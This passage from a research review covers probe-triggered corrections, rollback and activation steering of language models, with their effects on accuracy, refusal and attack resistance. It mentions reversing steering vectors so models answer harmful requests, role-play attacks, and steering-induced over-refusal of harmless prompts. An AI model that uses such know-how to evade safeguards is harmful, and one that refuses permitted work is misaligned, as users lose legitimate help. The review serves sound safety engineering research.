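| Wrong operation | 16 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong percentage base | 11 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| All | 65 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 16 | 4 / 1 |
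| Change in accuracy | | 0 | +7.7 points | +4.6 points |

Reprompting changed no outcomes here, although the paper's abstract describes it as breaking about as many traces as it rescues. Replacing the step rescued the most answers but also made 16 correct answers wrong. The models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without a planted error, so if these 65 traces were typical, at most about 20 were right to begin with, and replacement made most of those wrong.

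Goel and colleagues favour branch and pick, which also rescued four traces and broke none on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen, however, replacement had the larger net gain, so branch and pick is better there only if breaking a right answer is at least 13% worse than leaving a wrong one uncorrected. Branch and pick also raised total computation about tenfold. The counts are too small to establish which is better. An action equally likely to rescue or break a trace would produce four rescues and no breaks one time in 16, and a split of 21 to 16 could easily arise by chance.

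Replacement removed much of what the probe was detecting. Before replacement, the probe fired on 96% to 100% of the traces with errors, and afterwards it fired on 32% to 39%. Accuracy rose far less, probably because the model had to redo the step with the same weak arithmetic.

Replacing a step works better when the system has rules for what the step should contain. A probe can indicate that a step is wrong, but it doesn't specify how to correct it. *Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) instead used written rules to check a model's reasoning about sudden hearing loss. When a step broke the clinical protocol, the system edited it or had the model write it again. This raised the share of answers that followed the protocol from 25.1% to 83.5% for the target condition, and from 58.9% to 77.9% for a contrasting one. The cases came from templates, which makes it easier to write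 rules that fit them.

### Casting doubt on a sound step

All 65 Qwen traces contained a planted error, so they don't show what happens when the reasoning is sound and the alarm is false. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) measured that case on four open models solving school and competition math problems.

After each step, the models wrote one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence in the whole solution so far. These were useless as an alarm because the models still reported an average confidence of 95% to 99.9% at the first wrong step. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first error in each solution, cut the text off there, and set both percentages to either 10% or 95%. The model then wrote eight continuations. Theron did the same after sound steps to simulate a false alarm. In half the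 tests, the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine the work whenever the second percentage was below 50%.

The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer, first with the 95% tag and then with the 10% tag. The last column shows the precision a detector needs before adding the 10% tag does more good than harm.

| Model and prompt | After a wrong step, 95% → 10% | After a sound step, 95% → 10% | Break-even precision |
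|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, told to re-examine | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to re-examine | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B, told to re-examine | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% | 81.4% |
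| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4, told to re-examine | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% | 20.5% |

Let G be the gain after a wrong step and L the loss after a sound one. The action helps on average when

precision > L / (G + L)

This is the general rule for acting on an alarm, with gains and losses both measured in correct answers. For Llama without the extra instruction, G is 20.8 − 10.6 = 10.2 points and L is 81.8 − 68.8 = 13.0 points, so the break-even precision is 13.0 / 23.2, or 56.0%. Acting on 100 alarms produces about three more correct answers than before if 70% of the alarms are correct, and about four fewer if 40% are.

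This threshold is probably too low for Llama, because Theron compares the 10% tag with an artificial 95% tag, while an operator would compare it with doing nothing. When Llama kept its own percentages after a wrong step, it reached the right answer 13.4% of the time, so the 10% tag gains only 7.4 points. Theron did not test sound steps with their original percentages, but if the tag still loses 13.0 points there, the break-even precision rises to 64%. But the tests included only problems that each model solves some of the time. A false alarm on an easy problem may do less damage, which would lower the threshold.

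An operator cannot reuse one model's threshold on another because the models differ too much. Telling the model to re-examine its work lowered the required precision for Qwen and Phi-4 but raised it for Llama and Mistral. The figures for Phi-4 are the least certain, since they come from 25 wrong steps and 18 sound ones.

A note can fail to make the model reconsider. Without the extra instruction, Qwen showed signs of reconsidering in only 12.5% of its continuations after a wrong step. Adding the instruction raised Llama's rate to 92.3%, but Llama also reconsidered 91.7% of the time after sound steps and often abandoned a correct solution. A stronger note therefore doesn't help the model distinguish good steps from bad ones. Theron also tried stating explicitly that a particular step contained an error. This raised Llama's success rate after wrong steps to 35.2%, but Theron did not try it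 after sound steps, where it might do even more damage. No model repaired more than 43% of its errors under any condition, even though the note was always in exactly the right place.

A detector that is precise enough now may become too imprecise as the model improves, because wrong steps become rarer. If it catches 80% of wrong steps and flags 5% of sound ones, its precision is 64% when one step in ten is wrong, which is just enough for Llama. When one step in twenty is wrong, its precision falls to 46% and the same action does harm.

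With a 5% false positive rate per step, 22.6% of solutions would receive at least one false alarm before an error at step six. Most solutions aren't ruined by a false alarm. On Llama, each one lowered the success rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, so the overall loss would be about three to five points, not the 22.6 that Theron counts.

### Rolling back unfinished text

Rollback removes the suspect text from the context, so the model no longer builds on it. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses rollback to prevent harmful answers. Its detector is a separate model that reads the text, but a probe could replace it. The system hides the latest 40 tokens from the user and checks the answer every 20 tokens. After an alarm, it discards the hidden tokens and the model writes new ones, up to five times.

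Rolling back and sampling again reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers to the test prompts only slightly, from 12.3% to 10.1%. The rate fell to 4.5% when the system first had the model write a short criticism of its own answer, beginning "oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and replaced the discarded text with it. The quality score, the share of comparisons won against GPT-4o, was 56.0 with the self-criticism and 58.3 without it.

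A false alarm does little harm with plain rollback, because the user only waits for another 40 tokens and gets text of about the same quality. With self-criticism, a harmless answer ends up with an apology for something the model did not do, and the model may then refuse. Hu and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

Users waited for 57 tokens on average, including the 40-token initial buffer. At 50 tokens per second, that is just over a second. Longer waits reduced harm further, but mainly when the system used them for a larger buffer. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts reduced the rate of harmful answers to about 4.5% at best, while larger buffers reduced it to about 1%. This is probably because an answer often takes a harmful turn more than 20 tokens before the detector fires, so a short rollback doesn't remove the cause.

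*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a version that does read activations. A diffusion model does not write from left to right, so the system can erase words anywhere in the text. After the model completes the first block, a linear probe with about 4,000 parameters scores the average activation. If the score indicates unsafe text, the system erases the suspect positions and the model fills them in again, with steering to keep it from repeating the content.

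Rollback is most useful when the system can reliably check the result. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, applied it to programming. Their system runs the available tests after each new line of code and returns to the line where the error occurred. If the same place keeps failing, it returns to the statement the model was least certain about, judging by its output probabilities. With a budget of 1,536 tokens per problem, including discarded tokens, rollback solved up to 26 percentage points more problems than starting again from the beginning. Most of the gain came from the tests, and using uncertainty to choose where to return added only a little.

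### Choosing among finished answers

A probe can also run after the model has finished. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a solution to a math problem is wrong. On Qwen2.5-3B it reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence.

They first asked the model to revise its answers. When it revised all of them, accuracy fell from 60% to 57%. When it revised only the wrong ones, accuracy rose by one point, which is the most that even a perfect detector could have gained. Revision therefore corrected one answer in 100 and made four correct ones wrong. Theron's models corrected more, perhaps because the note came directly after the faulty step.

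They then had the model write 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest probe score.

| How the system chooses | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest probe score | 62% | 70% |
| Most common answer | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect choice | 88% | 91% |

The probe did little better than chance on one model and slightly worse on the other. A simple vote beat it on both and needed no access to activations.

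The high AUROC is misleading because it comes from comparing solutions to different problems. A probe can get a high AUROC by recognising hard problems, but this doesn't help it choose between two solutions to the same problem. On 18 problems for which the 3B model produced both right and wrong solutions, the average scores of the right and wrong solutions differed by only 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. An operator who wants to select answers with a probe should therefore test it on several answers to the same request. Voting is usually better for math, but it requires answers that the system can match exactly, which rules out essays and most advice.

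### Correcting a claim within the answer

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to correct factual errors while Gemma 3 12B is still writing. One probe marks the factual claims in the text, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. If the second probe's score is at least 0.7, the system pauses the answer and prompts the model, in a separate context, to choose whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim and to write a sentence doing so. The system inserts any correction or retraction after the claim, and the model continues from there.

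In the most thorough version, the model writes 32 proposals. A majority vote picks one of the three actions, and another probe selects the best proposal for that action. Prasad and colleagues also trained the model to write proposals that these probes score highly.

The whole system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 13 percentage points came from resolving the flagged claims. Another 10 came from the training, which made the model more accurate even without corrections. The remaining 35 came from the model making fewer false claims after corrections appeared earlier in its answer. The number of factual claims per answer fell only from about 64 to 59, so writing less does not alone explain the reduction.

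The probes caught 56% of the false claims. The model corrected 22% of those and properly retracted 36%, but mishandled the other 42%. Without the training and the 32 proposals, it resolved only about 21% of the claims caught.

About 15% of the alarms flagged true claims, roughly one per answer. Before training, the model left between 29% and 44% of these claims alone. After training, it corrected or retracted almost all of them. The training gave no reward for maintaining a claim, so the model learned to treat every alarm as correct. On average, each answer had about three errors resolved and lost 0.9 true claims. The 58% already accounts for this loss, but a reader who sees a true statement withdrawn cannot tell that the alarm was false.

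Prasad and colleagues' probe for corrections did choose well among several proposals. When the untrained model wrote 256 proposals per claim, the probe's choices resolved about 34% of the errors, compared with 21% when the model graded its own proposals. Prasad and colleagues trained this probe on about 490,000 graded examples of what it had to judge, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained on solutions to 100 problems. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both the training examples and the final results, so the probe may partly have learned Gemini's preferences.

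Choosing among many proposals also takes a lot of computation. Generating 32 proposals of about 180 tokens for each of six alarms adds some 35,000 tokens to a single answer. The published figures imply that, after training, one proposal per alarm reduced false claims by about 57%, almost as much as 32 did.

In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction made the model reject the user's question. One user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case. The model first corrected a detail about it, then wrongly retracted a later claim, saying it knew of no such case. For the rest of the answer, it kept discussing the case and taking back what it had written. A typical answer triggered about six alarms, but the system allowed up to 30 corrections per answer, so a lower limit would have ended this loop much sooner.

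## How to change activations during generation

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas retries and rollbacks change the text it works from. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to find a direction that controls the behaviour and to decide how far to move the activations along it.

### Finding a direction

Developers usually obtain a steering vector by subtracting one average from another. They collect texts that show a property and texts that don't, run both sets through the model, and record the activations at one layer:

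v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose an activation has only three numbers. The average activation is (2.4, 3.2, 1) for hostile replies and (1.2, 1.6, 1) for polite ones. Subtracting the polite average from the hostile one gives the steering vector for hostility, (1.2, 1.6, 0). Dividing this vector by its length, 2, gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

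Turner and colleagues introduced this technique in 2023 as activation addition. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), they took the difference between the activations of two prompts and added it at one token position. In 2024 Rimsky and colleagues extended the technique to contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages this difference over many pairs of prompts and adds the resulting vector at every token the model generates. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes building each pair from a multiple-choice question, with the answer that shows the behaviour attached to one copy of the question and the answer that doesn't attached to the other.

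The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, including accidental ones. If the hostile answer were always option A, the vector would partly represent "A". *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task as common contaminants. A refusal vector built from short refusals and long helpful answers may mostly make replies shorter.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) reduces this problem by matching tokens. For each activation in the first set, it finds the most similar activation in the second set and subtracts it, which cancels much of what belongs to the word itself. When no matched opposites exist, developers can instead subtract the average over all their examples, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) explains.

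A sparse autoencoder offers directions without any contrasting sets. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Each direction d has a feature value f, which is zero on most text:

f = max(0, w · h + b)

Here w · h + b is a weighted sum like the one a linear probe computes, but the autoencoder learns the weights w and the constant b. People label a feature by looking at the texts where its value is high. In 2024 Anthropic researchers changed the behaviour of Claude 3 Sonnet by setting single features to chosen values. Operators of some open models don't need to train an autoencoder. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents steering software that can fetch ready-made features from a public library.

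### Four edits to one activation

In this example, the activation is h = (1, 3, 2). Its component along u is h · u = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, halfway between the polite average of 2 and the hostile average of 4. An autoencoder has a hostility feature with d = u, w = (0.5, 1, 0.5) and b = −3, which gives f = 1.5. The table shows four ways to make the reply less hostile, and what each would do to an average polite activation mistakenly flagged as hostile.

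| Edit | Formula | New activation | Component along u | Component of an average polite activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector with strength α = −1 | h + αv | (−0.2, 1.4, 2) | 3 → 1 | 2 → 0 |
| Remove the component | h − (h · u)u | (−0.8, 0.6, 2) | 3 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| Cap the component at τ = 2 | h − max(h · u − τ, 0)u | (0.4, 2.2, 2) | 3 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Set the feature to c = 0 | h + (c − f)d | (0.1, 1.8, 2) | 3 → 1.5 | 2 → 2 |

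All four methods move the activation along the same line and differ only in how far. Addition moves every activation by the same amount and can strengthen a property as well as weaken it. Removal sets the component along the direction to zero, which suits a property that should never influence the output. But zero isn't always neutral, and in this example it is well below the polite average. Affine concept editing, one of the five methods that Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compare in *STEERINGSAFETY*, therefore adds a correction after removing the component. A cap changes only activations beyond the limit. Setting a feature doesn't affect harmless text if the feature is zero there, and a high value of c forces the property to appear.

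A cap can also be a minimum. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds a direction that runs from the other characters a model can play towards its usual assistant persona, and keeps the component from falling too low:

h − min(h · u − τ, 0)u

The paper sets the limit τ at the 25th percentile of the components in 912,000 sample responses, some from the normal assistant and some from the model playing other roles. Capping reduced harmful responses to prompts that use role-play to get harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no loss on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and limits by comparing results on these same measures, so the 60% figure may be slightly too high. The limit is also close to the average component for normal assistant replies, so if the values spread evenly around that average, capping slightly raises the component in about half of those replies too.

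A limit that suits one kind of text may not suit another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that limits set on English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary state in some language lies below the English minimum, the limit will constantly change harmless conversations.

### Which layer and which tokens

Most developers steer in the middle layers. Siu and colleagues tried every second layer from a quarter to four fifths of the way through the model. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) reports tests in which steering in middle and late layers promoted words more closely related to the intended concept than steering in early layers did.

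The layer where a probe detects a concept best may not be the best layer to steer. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), probes at layers 12 and 16 of a Qwen model detected empathy equally well, but steering succeeded 58.3% of the time at layer 12 and 75% at layer 16. Changing a single layer may also not be enough. *The Assistant Axis* had to cap activations at several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

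CAA steers every generated token, but Zhu and Zhu (2026) show in *One Token Can Be Enough* that this is often unnecessary. They steered only the last prompt token, or a run of five tokens starting there. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. Across four models and five tasks, these short edits often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and preserved more of the model's general ability, though continuous steering was sometimes stronger.

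A short edit still influenced how models formatted their final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu could not determine whether the altered activations or the words the model had already written carried the effect forward.

A stronger edit at one token can partly replace weaker edits at many, because later tokens collect information from earlier ones through attention, a weighted average. To match a strength of λ at many positions, the single edit needs a strength of

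β = λ × (attention on all the steered positions) / (attention on the one position)

If λ is 0.1 and the last prompt token receives a twentieth of the attention on the steered positions, β is 2. This value matches the output of one attention component in one layer, so it is only a starting point for finding a strength that produces the right behaviour.

### Towards refusal or away from harm

An operator who wants less harmful output can strengthen refusal or weaken the traits that make answers harmful. Users can see a refusal, but steering towards refusal causes over-refusal when the request is harmless. Steering away from a harmful trait usually still gives the user an answer. When *The Assistant Axis* steered models towards the assistant persona, refusals rose only slightly in some models, and the models mostly answered the question harmlessly. Asked for tactics against businesses that damage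 the environment, Llama suggested boycotts instead of vandalism and cyberattacks. A user with a legitimate question loses less this way than with a refusal, but may not notice that the system has changed the answer.

Steering can also work better in one direction than the other. In the empathy study, steering the Dolphin model towards empathy worked 94.4% of the time, while steering it away broke the model's output. An operator should therefore test the vector with the same sign that the service will use. Anyone who controls the serving code can also reverse the sign. Siu and colleagues use steering to make models answer harmful requests so that they can measure the side effects.

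### From no effect to broken text

Steering at a very low strength has no visible effect, because the most probable token stays the same. As the strength increases, the output can change suddenly. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, steered the small model Gemma 2 2B to stop wrapping its data output in formatting marks. The marks always appeared below a strength of 2.5 and never appeared above 3.5. All the steered answers were still correct.

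Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the usual pattern with a simplified mathematical model and find it in eleven language models. As the strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. In the simplified model, tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones, which leaves a range where the intended words are likely and the model still has many words to choose from. At small strengths, average prediction error increases with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase. Even within the useful range, the steered tone may not suit the request. When Xu and colleagues applied a happiness vector to a request to comfort someone whose dog had died, the model called the loss "a very special and joyful occasion".

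At very high steering strengths, the prompt has almost no effect on the output. Models rescale each activation to a standard size before producing a token. Adding 100u to h = (1, 3, 2) gives (61, 83, 2), and dividing by its length gives about (0.59, 0.81, 0.02). This is almost exactly u, so the model gives high probability to the same few tokens whatever the user asked. Under excessive steering, Gemma 2 2B repeated "Paris Paris Paris" and a small Llama model wrote "TokTokTok".

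Steering strengths do not carry over between models. For the same behaviour, Galeone and colleagues needed a strength of 15 on Gemma, 5 on Qwen and 1 on Llama. They steered Llama in the opposite direction because it already behaved as intended. According to earlier work reviewed in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), a single strength often fails across different prompts too.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength in two steps. The developer first finds the highest strength that doesn't make the output degenerate. One sign of degeneration is that a few tokens take nearly all the probability. Below that limit, the developer picks the strength at which the output shows the desired property most while the loss of quality stays below a set amount. For a safety system, the trial prompts should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

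### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Steering along the weights of a working probe may not change the model's output, because a probe is trained only to separate the labelled examples. Suppose the third number in an activation always revealed a made-up fact, but the later layers ignored that number. A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) would detect every case, but changing the number would not affect the output.

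Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. Probes on the model's activations distinguished the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but the model still often made up answers about the invented things. The researchers then tried to make it refuse by steering with several signals that detect invented names.

| Signal | How well it detects invented names | Effect of steering with it |
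|---|---|---|
| Difference of mean activations | AUROC of about 1 | Fewer refusals and more invention |
| Direction from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", minus confident ones such as "The" | AUROC of about 1 | Invented answers fell from about 70% to about 40% |
| A sparse-autoencoder feature | High on 88% of invented names and no real ones | No change in refusals, even at 50 times the normal value |

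The second direction was almost at a right angle to the direction that produces refusals (83 degrees, a cosine of 0.12). Turning it 15 degrees towards refusal worked better. On a new set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. On this set, Galeone and colleagues compared the rotated direction only with no steering, so the unrotated direction might have done almost as well. With only 55 real questions, the actual rate of false refusals could be nearly 10%.

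The angle between a detector's direction and the steering direction does not predict which behaviours an operator can steer, so the operator has to test the steering itself. For the formatting marks, a single direction both detected and controlled the behaviour, yet a second detector built from average activations was nearly at a right angle to that direction.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general explanation. For a small step along a direction v, the change in the probability of words that express a concept is approximately

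σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

Jv is the change in each token's score, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. σ is the standard deviation and Corr is the correlation, both weighted by the tokens' current probabilities.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the change affects the later layers. These layers responded mainly to changes along the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the available dimensions, and the directions varied with the text.

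Responsiveness, the second factor, depends on how likely the concept already is. If the concept's words have a total probability q, then σ(r) = √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% but only 0.03 when q is 0.1%. With the other factors equal, the same small push towards refusal therefore has about 16 times as much effect when the probability of refusal is 50% as when it is 0.1%. Larger pushes were similarly limited. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%.

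The last factor, alignment, measures whether the change favours the right words. It can be negative, in which case a vector meant to promote a concept suppresses it.

Across 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Differences of means had 26% more capacity than probe weights, which supports using them for steering even when a probe detects the concept better. Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to directions that the later layers react to. This raised the median effect of steering by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, and lowered detection accuracy by only 3%.

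In other experiments, steering along probe directions gave little or no control. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along hallucination-probe directions corrected 0% of the errors, across several model designs and sizes. The paper concludes that such probes should trigger a different response, such as abstaining or looking the fact up. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) steered along directions that predicted how a model would handle errors in its reasoning. Among the examples that were easiest to change, steering along one direction altered at most 5% of the answers. Steering along eight directions at once, at a high strength, altered 14 of 57, but that was the best result from many settings.

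Developers can also remove a direction to find out whether the model normally uses it. Adding the direction isn't enough to show this, because a large enough addition may change the output even along a direction the model doesn't normally use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested removal on directions that predict when a model will give in to a user. Removing two of them changed nothing, although one had predicted the behaviour significantly better than chance. Removing a third, which was the best predictor, reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points.

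### What serving a steered model requires

Steering requires control of the model's weights and the program that runs it, so a company that uses a model through an ordinary API cannot steer it unless the provider offers steering. An operator with its own copy installs a hook, a piece of code that runs when a chosen layer finishes and changes the result before the next layer starts. The serving program vLLM stores the activation in two parts, so the hook has to edit their sum (*VERS*, 2026).

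Serving programs also save time by recording the many small calculations that produce a token as a CUDA graph, which the graphics processor replays as a unit. According to *Foundry* (2026), generation is noticeably slower without these recordings. An ordinary hook runs only when the recordings are turned off. The November 2026 version of *vLLM Hook v1* gets around this by including the steering operation in the recording.

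Within a batch, the hook must edit only the activations of the flagged request. *vLLM Hook v1* lets each request have its own vector, strength and layers.

Steering earlier tokens also changes the cached calculations for those tokens, which continue to affect later replies after the steering stops. *Improving Activation Steering* calls this contamination and finds that it makes long conversations less and less coherent. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the share of replies under CAA that were both fluent and on the intended topic fell from 36% at the start of a conversation to 10% after 20 turns. With an instruction in the prompt instead, the share fell from 91% to 71%. Each method's strength was chosen on the first turn, so a weaker setting might have stayed effective for longer.

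To stop steering completely, the server has to recompute the affected part of the cache. It must also keep steered entries out of other users' requests, because providers often reuse the cache when requests share an opening such as a system prompt. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that vLLM can also drop intended steering without notice when it recomputes its cache.

The edit takes almost no arithmetic. Adding a vector of n numbers takes 2n operations per token, while one layer needs about 24n² before counting attention, according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026). With n = 4,096, that is about 8,000 operations against 400 million. The measured delay is much larger than this ratio suggests. Xu and colleagues timed a model with 1.5 billion parameters on answers of up to 2,048 tokens, adding vectors of zeros so that the text stayed the same.

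| Steering | Tokens per second, one request | Tokens per second, many requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 7,563 |
| One vector at one layer | 58.6 (−14%) | 7,244 (−4%) |
| One vector at all 28 layers | 56.8 (−16%) | 7,074 (−6%) |
| Three vectors at all 28 layers | 52.3 (−23%) | 6,854 (−9%) |

Steering 28 layers was hardly slower than steering one, so most of the delay comes from the software around the edit. The choice of software therefore greatly affects speed. With all layers steered and many requests running at once, two older research libraries produced only 317 and 653 tokens per second.

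*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) measured a larger delay with its own software. The time per token rose from about 10 to 15 milliseconds for a single request, and the gap grew with more requests. The paper proposes editing the cache once, after the model has read the prompt, which added almost no delay. But a single edit at that point can't be used to respond to an alarm that comes halfway through the answer.

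## What steering does to capability and safety

Every layer after the edit works from the altered activations, so steering can change much more than the operator intended. It may make the model worse at ordinary tasks and easier to attack. Measured losses on ordinary tasks range from none to a collapse in performance. The results on attacks are more consistent, and in most of them, steering meant to make a model more helpful also made it easier to attack.

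### A refusal feature that spoiled arithmetic

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after the model's sixth layer. To find features linked to refusal, they asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails and identified the features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, of which there were fewer than 100. They then set candidate features to a high value and counted refusals on 250 test prompts. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect.

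They then held this feature at 10 or 12 throughout the test conversations. For comparison, they tested an unsteered model with an instruction in the prompt to consider safety first. The harmful and harmless requests in the table come from XSTest and from WildGuard, a collection that includes many prompts imitating real attacks.

| | Unsteered | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | Instruction in the prompt |
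|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Successful attacks spread over several messages | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
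| GSM8K (school math) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Raising the feature from 10 to 12 blocked another 5 in 100 harmful WildGuard prompts, but it also blocked another 28 in 100 harmless ones and halved the math score. A score of 36% on MMLU is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options. The steered model chose option C much more often than any other. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the exam answers, so the low score came from wrong answers.

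The instruction in the prompt barely lowered exam scores and stopped slightly more of the multi-message attacks than the strongest steering. It was much less effective on the harmful WildGuard prompts and made the model refuse more than half of the harmless XSTest ones, so neither method is better on every test. But an operator considering steering should try an instruction first, because doing so takes minutes and needs no access to the activations.

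The result was similar on Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and school math from 78.9% to 60.7%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts reportedly rose from 8% to 60.65%. The math score after steering is also given as 60.65%, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

### Is refusal tied up with general ability?

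O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the features behind refusal may be more entangled with general ability than researchers had thought. On this view, the model uses the same direction in its activations for refusing and for unrelated tasks such as arithmetic, so changing one disturbs the other.

A control experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is evidence against refusal being a special case. When they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, exam scores fell even further in some cases. The model also made things up, for instance that the computer scientist Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They conclude that the losses come from a general limitation of feature steering and not clearly from a conflict between safety and ability.

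A simpler explanation for both features is that they are normally zero on most math problems, so holding one at a high value on every token gives the later layers activations unlike those they learned to process. The size of the change cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three other models in random directions, which moved ratings of the models' behaviour by only about 0.007 on a scale from 1 to 4. Directions learned from examples typically moved an unrelated behaviour by 0.20 to 0.25 when they had a detectable effect, about 30 times as much. Shafran and Geva found that later layers respond strongly to only a few directions, and a learned direction is more likely to include some of those. Steering Phi-3 Mini by the same amount in a random direction would help to show how much of its loss came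 from size alone.

### Which other behaviours move

Siu and colleagues use "entanglement" for something they can measure, namely how far steering one behaviour changes others. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with five methods. The aim was either to make the model answer harmful requests, to reduce made-up claims or to reduce social bias. They then tested the steered model on 17 datasets, which also cover reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgment, and social behaviour such as flattery. Their measure is

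entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

where the average runs over all the datasets outside the steered area. Squaring counts improvements and losses alike and gives large changes more weight. With 16 such datasets, a change of 40 points on one and none on the others gives an entanglement of 10, and so does a change of 10 points on all 16. An operator therefore needs the separate results as well as the total.

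Social behaviour changed most, with losses of up to 76%. Models steered to answer harmful requests also became more flattering and did more to keep the user talking. Steering against made-up claims shifted Gemma's political opinions to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering Llama to stop contradicting a source text also made it partly compliant with harmful requests. Some side effects were beneficial, such as Llama and Qwen becoming less likely to distort a user's opinion while rewording it when they were steered to answer harmful requests.

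Reasoning scores barely moved, with an entanglement below 2%, but two features of the study make this result less reassuring. Siu and colleagues screened out steering directions that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary requests, and without this filter overall entanglement often more than doubled. One of their two reasoning tests, GPQA, is also so hard that models of this size probably score little better than guessing, so steering could not lower their scores much.

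Ong and colleagues tried to steer 67 behaviours, from concise writing to detecting harmful intent, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They succeeded with 47 to 52 of them, depending on the model. Another language model then rated every answer on all 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour typically caused statistically significant changes in 22 to 33 of the other 66, or between a third and a half.

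Many vectors made the model either terser or more expansive, with more initiative and longer explanations, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering a model to be concise will therefore probably make it explain less and offer less help unasked. About half of the significant effects remained after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

The side effect between two behaviours can also change sign depending on which one is steered. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. The effect of a refusal vector on honesty therefore isn't a reliable guide to the effect of an honesty vector on refusal.

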